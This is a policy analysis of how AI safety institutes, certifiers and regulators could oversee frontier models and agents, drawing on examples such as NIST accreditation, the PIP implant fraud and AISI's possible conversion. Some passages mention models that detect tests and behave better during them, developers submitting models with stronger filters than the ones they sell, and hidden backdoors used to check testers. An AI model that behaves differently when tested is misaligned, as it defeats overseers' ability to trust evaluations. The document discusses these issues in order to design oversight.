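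Expert civil servants can also resist pressure to change a test result, because the law generally lets agencies dismiss them only for poor performance or misconduct. This protection is weakening. Gorsuch pointed to a 2026 rule that removes it from tens of thousands more policy-related jobs. *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress may protect lower-ranking officials. But the Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger said its language was broad enough that Trump might gain direct control over virtually all federal employees, according to the ABA Journal. In the autumn, an appeals court was due to consider the firing of two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026).

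Congress could reduce the risk by separating the staff who test models from those who issue orders. The reasoning in *Slaughter* applies most clearly to people who exercise executive power, and a tester who only measures how often an AI agent fails exercises little of it.

A duty to publish would make it harder to suppress a finding. The act could require the office to publish each evaluation within 60 days, except for trade secrets and classified details, and to tell Congress within a week if anyone outside the office asked for a change. A president could still fire the head of the office to stop a report, but Congress would know that a report was missing.

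An inspector general, who audits an agency from within, could check whether the office treated rival developers evenly. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen without doing so. A judge later ruled that the firings broke the law but did not reinstate anyone.

Congress could also put several people in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests rules on how many members must be present or agree before a commission can act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes for any decision, the president's three allies could not act without one of the two members from the other party. If the president fired those two, as Trump did at the FTC, the commission could do nothing until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

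This would stop a president from using the commission against a disfavoured developer, but not from paralysing it. A president who wanted no supervision might be content to leave a seat empty. The commission would also be too slow in an emergency, unless the act let its chair issue short suspensions without the other commissioners' approval.

### The case for presidential control

Many supporters of *Slaughter* would not want these substitutes to work too well. Alessandra Caruso (2026) argues in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that protection from firing created officials who could set policy, enforce it and judge disputes "with no meaningful check on their power". Roberts similarly wrote that voters need to know whom to blame when the government uses its power badly. He added that agencies outside the president's control often become more dependent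 on Congress instead of becoming politically independent.

This argument has some force for AI. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster. But how much risk to accept in return for new medicines or faster growth is a political choice, and an expert's preference on that should not count for more than a voter's.

Independence does not guarantee expertise either. William Humphrey, whose firing led to the 1935 case, was a former congressman with close ties to lumber companies in the north-west. Gorsuch recounts that the FTC had investigated that industry before Humphrey joined the commission. An AI commissioner with a fixed term and close ties to a frontier developer could do a lot of damage before the term ended.

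But elections do little to check decisions about individual companies. Voters can judge a president's general approach to AI, but few would hear that the White House had dropped a suspension order against one company. Gorsuch himself worried about a business "out of favor with the party in control of the White House", because a president can now direct several agencies against it at once. After the government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026, AI developers have reason to share that worry.

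Congress could let the president set general policy, such as how much risk is acceptable, while requiring officials to give written reasons for each order and letting courts review the orders promptly. A new president could then loosen or tighten the rules for everyone, but a developer that officials had singled out could use the written reasons as evidence in court.

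## Could the institutes certify AI systems, or license those who do?

Governments leave most product checks to private bodies, which test and certify products before they go on sale. A public authority intervenes mainly when something is wrong. An AI safety institute could join such a system without becoming a supervisor, and some of the roles in it would require no new law.

### How a smoke alarm gets its certificate

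Five bodies help ensure that smoke alarms in British shops work. A committee of engineers, manufacturers and fire specialists writes the standard, which sets how loud the alarm must be and how soon it must react to smoke. A laboratory lights test fires and measures how the alarm responds. A certification body reviews the results, inspects the factory and issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent. If a shop sells alarms without a valid certificate, trading standards officers can remove them from sale.

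Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, publish joint rules for the three middle jobs:

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories. They must use methods that they have shown to work, and must know how uncertain their measurements are.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. The person who decides on a certificate must not have done the testing, and the certifier may not help its client design the product.
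- ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditors, which may not offer the testing or certification services that they accredit others to provide.

For AI, most of the chain is missing, as the refund agent from the earlier example shows.

| Job | Smoke alarm | Refund agent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Standards committee | No agreed safety standard for such agents |
| Test | Fire laboratory | The developer, and perhaps a private tester |
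| Certify | Certification body | No established certifier |
| Accredit | UK Accreditation Service | No established programme for testers of agents |
| Enforce | Trading standards officers | Existing regulators, each within its own field |

Companies can already have their management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate means that an auditor found suitable procedures for handling risks, but it does not establish that any particular model is safe.

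Before a model could be certified, someone would have to decide how much danger is acceptable. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) says that AI has "no common measuring stick". It proposes that, within six months, NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies publish hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, similar to those biologists have for dangerous germs. That deadline is ambitious because researchers agree so little on how to measure loss of control.

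### NIST already accredits laboratories

A body can accredit others without being a regulator, as NIST does. Since 1976 its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program has assessed private and public laboratories in fields from asbestos analysis to voting systems. Assessors visit a laboratory and watch its staff work. In many fields they also send it samples whose contents they already know, and a laboratory that keeps getting them wrong can lose its accreditation. Assessors could test AI testing companies in the same way, by sending each one a model with a hidden backdoor to see which companies find it.

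Laboratories join NIST's accreditation programme by choice, but other public bodies can make accreditation necessary. In 1986 Congress required schools to inspect for asbestos and to use accredited laboratories to analyse the samples, and NIST did not have to enforce those requirements.

Encryption software is the closest precedent for AI. NIST writes the security requirements, and a vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its product against them. NIST and Canada's cyber security agency then review the laboratory's report and validate the product. Federal agencies must use validated encryption to protect sensitive information, so vendors that want their business have to pass. NIST fills three of the five jobs here, but it can't fine vendors. They remain free to sell unvalidated products to customers other than federal agencies.

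### Certifier, accreditor or author of the tests

AISI or CAISI could aim for any of three roles, and each has its own legal needs and conflicts of interest.

An institute that certified models would declare that they meet a standard. AISI could already do this for developers that volunteer, because a certificate without legal effect is only a published opinion. Making the certificate a condition of sale would require an act of Parliament. CAISI is less free to certify, because Congress would probably have to extend NIST's narrow certification powers first.

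A certifier has a conflict of interest because it has to defend its own past decisions. AISI was one of several testers of Fable 5's safeguards, so it could help investigate the weakness that Amazon's researchers reportedly found in them. If it had certified Fable 5, its staff would have been investigating their own mistake, and ministers might have preferred them to find that the weakness was minor. AISI also advises developers on repairing their safeguards, which could come close to the design help that ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certifiers to give.

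An accreditor would instead approve the private companies that test models. The US could start without Congress, because NIST's rules let its accreditation programme open a new field when a government agency or private organisation asks for one. CAISI could supply the technical requirements. Congress would need to act only to make developers use the accredited testers, and the FRONTIER Act would create a separate licensing system for that purpose under another official. In Britain, 2009 regulations make the UK Accreditation Service the only national accreditation body. AISI could advise it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose, but could not replace it unless the law changed.

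An institute that accredited testers would be judging organisations that do the same work as its own staff. ISO/IEC 17011 prohibits that combination, so AISI would have to give up model testing or separate it strictly from accreditation. Giving up testing would be a poor choice, because it is what AISI does best. The problem is smaller for NIST, whose accreditation programme is already separate from CAISI.

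The third role is to write the test methods that everyone else uses. This needs no new law, and both institutes already do some of it. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and CAISI drafts measurement guidance. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed a system with several tracks for writing standards, in which the institutes would have the central role and keep the tracks consistent.

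An institute that writes tests depends on developers for much of its knowledge of how models work, and developers may steer it towards tests they expect to pass. A developer can also train its next model on a published test, so the institute would have to publish the method but keep some of the questions secret, and choose which testers to trust with those questions.

Both institutes are therefore best suited to writing test methods, and NIST is suited to accreditation. Neither role would give an institute any power over a developer that refused to be tested.

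### What paid inspectors missed at PIP

In most certification systems, the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows what can go wrong. PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world, and for years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared.

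European law required PIP to get a certificate from an approved private body, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company. TÜV's inspectors visited the factory eight times over about a decade. They announced every visit, and PIP hid the industrial silicone beforehand. The inspectors did not test the implants or examine the company's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

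The fraud ended in March 2010, when French government inspectors visited the factory after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. American inspectors had visited ten years earlier to examine a different type of implant that PIP wanted to sell in the United States, and had written to the company about serious manufacturing faults.

PIP deceived TÜV, and it would be unfair to say that TÜV took money to ignore the fraud. But manufacturers can replace a certifier they find too inquisitive, so certifiers have little reason to do more than the rules require. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had signs of a problem. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. EU law now requires certifiers to make surprise visits to medical device manufacturers.

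An AI developer could deceive a tester more easily than PIP did, by submitting a model with stronger filters than the one it sells. A model may also detect a test and behave better during it, without anyone at the company intending this. A tester would need to compare test results with records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which a paying client might not want to share.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that experience "from the financial industry to aviation" has repeatedly shown the limits of outside assessment. She wants a channel for telling others when a model fails a safety check. PIP's certifier had no bad result to pass on, and it was surgeons' reports of bad results that gave the government a reason to investigate.

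### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his plan for an American standards body on 14 July 2026. It follows the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which stockbrokers pay to oversee them. In Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the body would work as follows:

1. It sets benchmarks that define a frontier model and updates them as models improve. Models below the threshold, including most from startups and universities, are exempt.
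2. Developers voluntarily submit each frontier model for up to 30 days before release.
3. The body, federal agencies and the national laboratories test it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. They also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer may offer it in the United States.

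Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Industry would provide most of the money, to pay for computing and attract skilled staff. The body would at first design its tests with the developers and later write its own secret ones. It could also encourage private auditors and, in an emergency, coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

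Other chief executives wanted different institutions. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Hassabis's plan would require the least of developers at first, which may explain why rivals including Altman and Elon Musk praised it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped to have the body running "before year-end".

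Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was already considering a similar idea, an independent regulator that would vet AI models with the industry's help. Claims Journal reprinted the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which industry would fund the body and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee it. According to 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan.

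The comparison with FINRA leaves out the law that gives FINRA its power. Congress requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker it expels generally loses that business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. If an AI body without a similar law behind it expelled a developer, the developer could keep selling its models.

### Five problems with the plan

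Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the plan for the Council on Foreign Relations later that month. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Tabassi had been NIST's chief AI adviser, and both agencies would have to deal with such a body. They thought the FINRA model could be reasonable but raised five problems.

Their first concern was funding, and they compared an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but their interests can drift towards the industry's.

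An AI evaluator would face a secrecy problem that FINRA has never had. It would soon find things that matter to national security, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies controlled it too closely, it would lose its independence, but if they weren't involved, dangerous abilities might go unexamined.

Foreign governments would also hesitate to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. Developers might withhold models, and they employ most of the people able to test them. There is "no settled science of frontier assessment", so a pass would mean less than the public might assume.

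Their remedy is to split the work into three parts and pay for each differently. Money from outside the industry would fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Research institutions and non-profits would do the evaluations. For example, RAND, which can handle classified work, could be paired with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has expertise in civil rights. Developers would commit their money together with their models, including those they use only internally, for several years so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

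The split would deal with the conflict at PIP, because no developer would choose its own examiner. An institute could take the first part, since governments already pay AISI and CAISI to develop tests. But CAISI's changes of mission in 2025 and 2026 show that public money is not always neutral, and a specification that changed with each administration would be hard to certify against. The proposal also does not name anyone who could stop a model that fails. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls for enforceability.

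### The companies go ahead without the government

By September the federal plan had stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed new oversight, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

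OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the advice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

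Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the new authority would set standards for testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors. The companies had not explained how it would enforce any of this. 李 reports that they were still discussing whether it should test models itself, because some of those involved doubted that CAISI had the resources, and that nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards later. Some people feared that the authority would become a barrier to smaller competitors.

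Under the plan, developers would pay their auditors and also help to fund the accreditor, the body that certifies those auditors. An auditor that failed an important model might worry about losing both the developer's business and its own certification. NIST's accreditation programme could reduce this conflict of interest by approving the auditors instead, and the companies could ask it to do so without waiting for Congress.

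People disagree about self-regulation mainly because some fear the industry more and others fear the president more. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control, which is a serious argument after *Slaughter*. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on AI self-regulation, uses banking to argue the opposite and gives self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role alongside public oversight. The president could not fire a private authority's officials, but as the previous section explained, its harshest penalties would probably need review by a public agency that answers to the president.

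### A certificate for last month's agent

An AI agent can change every week, while a smoke alarm stays much the same for ten years. Suppose the developer of the shop's refund agent updates the model four times a year, the shop rewrites the agent's instructions every month, and the payment software it connects to changes every two months. That makes 22 changes a year, or about one every 17 days. If each change required a new certificate that took 30 days to issue, the agent would never have a current one.

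NIST's encryption programme has had this problem with much simpler products. When a vendor repairs a security flaw, the old validation does not automatically cover the new version. Reviews have sometimes taken more than a year, so customers have had to choose between the validated version and the repaired one.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial answer for medical devices that use AI. It can approve certain future changes in advance, along with the tests that the manufacturer must run each time. A certificate for the refund agent could similarly stay valid if the shop changed the agent's greeting, but lapse if the shop raised the £100 limit on refunds. This works for planned changes, but a new model may behave differently in ways that its developer did not expect.

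Interactions between agents are harder to certify than updates. If shoppers, shops and banks can each choose from ten agents, 30 certificates would cover every agent separately, but there would be 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) possible combinations of a shopper's, a shop's and a bank's agent. A new shopping agent would add another 100. All three agents in the duplicate refund could have held valid certificates, and so could all 1,000 agents that shared one model's blind spot.

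Payment card companies test cards and terminals against a common specification, so they don't have to test every card in every shop's terminal. The same method could prevent duplicate refunds if every service agent had to announce a refund as soon as it granted one, and every payient agent had to check for announcements before it reclaimed money. The 20 service and payment agents could then be tested one at a time, and this fault would disappear from all 1,000 combinations, though faults that nobody had thought of would remain.

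For this reason Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would certify "processes and continuous-monitoring regimes" instead of a single version of a model. An auditor would check that the bank keeps logs, retests its payment agent after each change, watches for unusual patterns and can switch the agent off quickly. This suits agents much better, but a company could still deceive the auditor, as PIP did. TÜV had certified PIP's quality system, and PIP followed the approved process only when TÜV was watching.

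An auditor of agents would therefore need to arrive without notice and read the logs of real transactions. The bank could agree to this in its contract with the auditor, and the auditor could withdraw the certificate if the bank later refused access. Unless a law required the certificate, the bank could keep using the agent without one.

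## Should the institute become the supervisor or advise a separate one?

If a legislature made AI safety checks compulsory, it could have the existing institute enforce them, or create a separate regulator and keep the institute as its adviser. People have argued about this most openly in Britain, where AISI has the expertise but no regulator is responsible for frontier AI.

### The case for conversion

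AISI already employs many of the British officials who know how to test a frontier model. A new regulator would need the same skills and would probably recruit some of its staff from AISI. If it wanted 40 specialists and hired 20 from AISI's technical staff of just over 100, AISI would lose almost a fifth of its experts and the regulator would still need 20 more. The Labour MP Alex Sobel cited AISI's expertise when he called it "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

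A combined body could also act on its findings sooner. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in July 2026 that AISI was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex. Suppose AISI's testers discover ten days before a launch that the software monitoring a developer's agents misses half of their actions. If AISI could issue orders, the testers could explain the fault directly to its own lawyers. A separate regulator's staff would have to read a report, ask questions and perhaps repeat the test, and by then the model might be on sale.

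New regulators also take years to set up. The UK government proposed one for online harms in April 2019, but later gave the job to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Even then, Ofcom could not enforce the first safety duties until March 2025. However, part of the delay was legislative, because Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until October 2023, and converting AISI would not avoid a similar wait for legislation.

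The fullest plan for conversion is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. AISI would become an independent regulator that issued licences of three kinds:

- Developers would need a training licence for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. They would have to explain how they would control its risks and shut it down.
- Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to check who their customers were.
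- Companies that built applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be automatic unless they significantly increased the model's abilities.

A board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The application licence is unusual because it would cover businesses that build agents, such as the maker of a shop's refund agent. But the plan would also create a lot of routine work, because AISI would have to license many data centres that were too small to be dangerous by themselves. A data centre at the compute threshold would need more than three years (10^8 seconds) to train one model at the training threshold.

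The campaign has since become less specific about AISI. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Sobel introduced in September 2026, does not name AISI but gives its powers to the Home Secretary, who could designate "a public authority" to use them. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel also proposed, would let a minister shut down British data centres in an emergency. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the human rights committee Sobel chairs called for a new oversight body less than a week after the bill's introduction.

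None of this is close to becoming law. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it. Ministers have also shown little interest in converting AISI. When a member of the Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, the government replied that it was committed to "rigorous, scientific research", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

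### The case for separation

Supervisors have to deal with urgent cases, which could crowd out AISI's research. Suppose AISI had to test 30 models a year and each test took eight people six weeks. The tests would take 1,440 person-weeks, or about 33 people working full time, which is a third of AISI's technical staff, before anyone had investigated an incident or prepared for an appeal. Research without a deadline, such as finding ways to measure loss of control, would probably suffer first.

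As the supervisor, AISI would also have to judge its own conduct. After AISI's testing incident in July, a separate regulator could have demanded the institute's logs and ordered it to monitor its tests properly. If AISI had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself, and a developer it later fined for a similar lapse would certainly have raised this as an objection.

Enforcement also attracts political pressure. A developer that loses a dispute may lobby ministers to cut the supervisor's budget, and if AISI became the supervisor, that budget would also fund its research. Ritchie and colleagues add that the case for separation may be stronger if the Trump administration regards foreign regulation of American models as overreach. A separate regulator could then take the blame in Washington while AISI kept working with CAISI. But separation might not protect AISI, because the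 White House asked developers to withhold models from it in September even though AISI had no powers.

Developers may confide less in an institute that can punish them. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, calls this a serious concern and proposes separate bodies with strict limits on the information they share. British cyber security already works roughly like this. The National Cyber Security Centre helps organisations deal with attacks but cannot fine them, while the Information Commissioner's Office can fine them if personal data is at stake. In 2023 they agreed that the centre would pass on what an organisation had told it in confidence only with that organisation's consent. The commissioner can also reduce a fine for an organisation that sought the centre's help.

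Limits on sharing information with a separate supervisor would make AISI's findings less likely to lead to action. If AISI learned in confidence about the faulty monitoring software, it might be unable to tell the only body that could order a repair. The law could make an exception for serious danger, but developers would then worry about how officials might interpret it. Ritchie also notes that AISI's warnings may already expose a company to negligence claims, so separation would not remove every reason for a developer to avoid learning about problems.

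The Tony Blair Institute suggested the National Data Guardian as a model for AISI. The guardian issues guidance on health data and is independent of the health department by law, but leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner's Office. The Tony Blair Institute also warned that an earlier government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had become less effective because ministers never gave it the independence they had planned.

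The same think tank had earlier wanted a closer link. *tony blair institute ai safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a national laboratory that would be the "brain" of both a British regulator and an international one. It argued that regulators and researchers would have to work unusually closely together because controlling AI would remain a research problem.

### A regulator that sets principles

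Ritchie and colleagues propose a new regulator for frontier developers that could take enforcement action. It would require developers not to expose society to intolerable risks, to protect their models from theft, and to give regulators, customers and companies that build on their models the information they need.

These are principles, so the regulator would let developers decide how to meet them. For example, a developer would choose its own jailbreak tests and show that they were good enough. A detailed rule might instead require it to test its model against 200 listed jailbreaks, and the list would soon be out of date.

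The proposal suggests several possible thresholds based on training computation. One would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest at the time. If the largest model had taken 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the regulator would cover models above 5 × 10^25, and the threshold would rise as developers trained larger models. Regulators might also need to consider a model's abilities and how many people use it.

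AISI would stay separate and inform the regulator's work, much as the National Cyber Security Centre advises on cyber security. But a regulator that enforces principles needs more expertise than one that checks compliance with a list of rules, because it has to judge whether a developer's unfamiliar method works. The regulator would have to rely heavily on AISI or hire similar experts.

The paper compares widely used models to the largest banks, because a fault in one such model could affect much of the economy. For agents, it suggests extra safeguards, such as human approval for certain actions, while existing regulators would watch for wider effects on markets. The new regulator it proposes could therefore address a flaw shared by 1,000 refund agents, but another body would have to deal with the bank's one-hour rule.

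Some politicians want to keep AISI without creating any new regulator. In a June 2026 Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer who had served in the previous government praised AISI but opposed a single AI regulator, and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles while also considering growth and innovation.

### When the regulator also promoted nuclear power

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. Two years later, the AEC's safety advisers said they did not have enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The AEC allowed construction anyway and did not publish their report. In 1957 Congress gave the advisers a statutory role and required them to publish their reports on proposed reactors. The Detroit reactor partly melted down in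 1966, without harming the public.

By the early 1970s, researchers at the national laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work in a serious accident. The division of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that paid for their research was also developing new reactors, and it gave those priority. At public hearings in 1972, several researchers disagreed with the AEC's safety criteria.

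Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. It moved the promotion of nuclear energy to a new energy research agency, and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. But Congress kept some research with regulation by giving the regulator its own research office, so that it would not have to rely on the promoters of nuclear power for safety evidence.

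This history is a strong argument against combining regulation with promotion, but it also suggests that a regulator should have its own experts. AISI does not build or sell AI, so making it a regulator would not recreate the AEC's conflict of interest. CAISI has a clearer conflict because its tasks include guarding American companies against foreign regulation, and Congress would need to remove that task before giving it enforcement powers.

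Some of the AEC's culture survived the split. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator, much of whose staff had come from the AEC.

### France merges its experts into the regulator

France separated nuclear expertise from enforcement for about two decades. The Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), with about 1,700 staff, did research and assessed safety. The nuclear safety authority, with about 500, made the decisions. IRSN published its opinions, so the public could see when the regulator disagreed with its advisers.

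In February 2023 the French government announced that it would merge the nuclear safety regulator with the institute that advised it. France planned to build at least six reactors and keep its older ones running longer. Ministers argued that a single body would decide faster and bring scarce experts together. These are also the main arguments for converting AISI.

Many IRSN staff went on strike. Opponents feared that decision-makers would pressure the experts, that the public would no longer see disagreements, and that experienced people would leave just as the workload grew. The National Assembly rejected the merger in March 2023, but parliament passed a separate government bill for it in 2024. The combined authority opened on 1 January 2025.

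French law tries to keep some of the old separation by requiring the authority to distinguish the people who assess a case from those who decide it, and to publish expert assessments. The government also moved IRSN's defence experts to the defence ministry. A converted AISI might similarly have to move some of its classified work, though its staff, unlike most of IRSN's, are already civil servants.

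The French authority is less than two years old, and serious nuclear accidents are so rare that its safety record cannot yet show whether the merger was wise. Departures of experts or a fall in the number of critical assessments would be earlier signs of trouble. France's experience before the merger shows that a regulator can work with a separate technical institute for many years, but France had far more nuclear experts to divide between the two bodies than Britain has AI testers.

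### Three designs compared

Parliament could also give AISI a right of access to models and records without letting it punish anyone for what it found. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has worked in a similar way since October 2023. It can enter hospitals and demand evidence, but it cannot order changes, and the law protects most of what staff tell it from disclosure. If an AI developer refused access, a court would have to enforce it.

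| | Converted institute | New regulator, with the institute as statutory adviser | Institute with compulsory access but no sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Compulsory | Compulsory for the regulator; the institute can keep voluntary access too | Compulsory, with a court's help |
| Speed | Short path from finding to order | Slower to set up, and advice must pass between two bodies | Quickest to set up, but nobody can order a repair |
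| Independence | Research and enforcement share a head and a budget | The regulator can investigate the institute | Less reason for lobbying, but ministers can ignore findings |
| Staffing | Keeps experts together; casework may displace research | Two bodies compete for experts unless they share them | Needs more testers but few enforcement lawyers |
| Cooperation | Most at risk | Better protected if confidentiality holds | Fairly well protected, though developers may fear publicity |

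Converting AISI into a supervisor has advantages for overseeing the few companies that build frontier models. It would know each company well, and its testers could follow a fault from discovery to repair. But supervising interacting agents involves many more businesses, some of which already have regulators. In the refund case, financial regulators could make the bank change its one-hour rule if someone showed them how the three agents behaved together. AISI could give that advice to financial, consumer and data protection regulators, while a new regulator covered businesses without a suitable supervisor, such as the shop. A separate regulator advised by AISI therefore seems the better design for agent ecosystems.

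Compulsory access without sanctions could come first, because it would require the fewest new staff. A short act could give AISI a legal right to the early access it temporarily lost in September. But ministers might then treat the problem as solved and never create a regulator.

The choice is different in the United States, where *Slaughter* leaves Congress freer to protect an office that only tests and reports than one that gives orders. This makes it more attractive there to give the institute compulsory access but no power to impose sanctions.

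### What each act would need

The table sets out the minimum contents of a British act for each design.

| | Converted institute | New regulator, with the institute as statutory adviser | Institute with compulsory access but no sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Prevent serious harm from AI, including from interacting agents; continue independent research | Regulator prevents serious harm; institute researches and advises | Find and explain serious risks |
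| Perimeter | Frontier developers, including their internal models; large users of agents; shared services | Same for the regulator; the institute may advise any regulator | Frontier developers; after an incident, any firm with relevant records |
| Powers | Demand information and access; preserve logs; make rules; order repairs; suspend; fine | Same for the regulator, which must respond to the institute's advice by a deadline | Demand information and access; preserve logs; publish findings; go to court if a firm refuses |
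| Appointments | Board and head with fixed terms; separate chief scientist; outside investigator for the institute's own incidents | Separate boards and heads, all with fixed terms | Head with a fixed term who reports to Parliament |
| Funding | Compulsory fees for enforcement; protected public grant for research | Compulsory fees for the regulator; grant over several years for the institute | Public grant over several years |
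| Confidentiality | Researchers may not pass voluntary disclosures to enforcement staff, except in serious danger | Same limit between the two bodies | No use of disclosures to punish the firm; exception for urgent warnings |
| Appeals | Fast appeal to a tribunal against orders and fines | Same, with the institute's advice available to the tribunal | Court can narrow a demand; firms can comment on draft findings |

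The objective should put safety clearly above growth. British bank supervisors have had a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness since 2023, and ministers might want the same for AI. The AEC's history is a reason to keep any growth objective secondary or leave it out.

Fixed terms would make the head harder to dismiss, but the act should also require that person to answer to Parliament. In July 2026 a Commons committee asked to meet AISI, and the request went unconfirmed for almost two months, according to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026) to AISI's director. A supervisor that could suspend a company's product should have to respond to Parliament sooner than that.

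A more modest act could borrow some useful powers from ControlAI's bill. Officials could order a company to preserve its logs, which would have helped the investigators who found that evidence about OpenAI's agents had disappeared. Inspectors could also test a model without the company watching or recording the test, so the company could not train its next model to pass.

The bill gives companies much weaker protection. It would let the Home Secretary suspend an activity for whatever period the notice specified, with no right of appeal. A company could seek judicial review, but the court would mainly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether the technical judgement was correct. An act that lets officials halt a frontier model should allow a tribunal with its own technical experts to hear the evidence within days and lift the order if the danger is not real.
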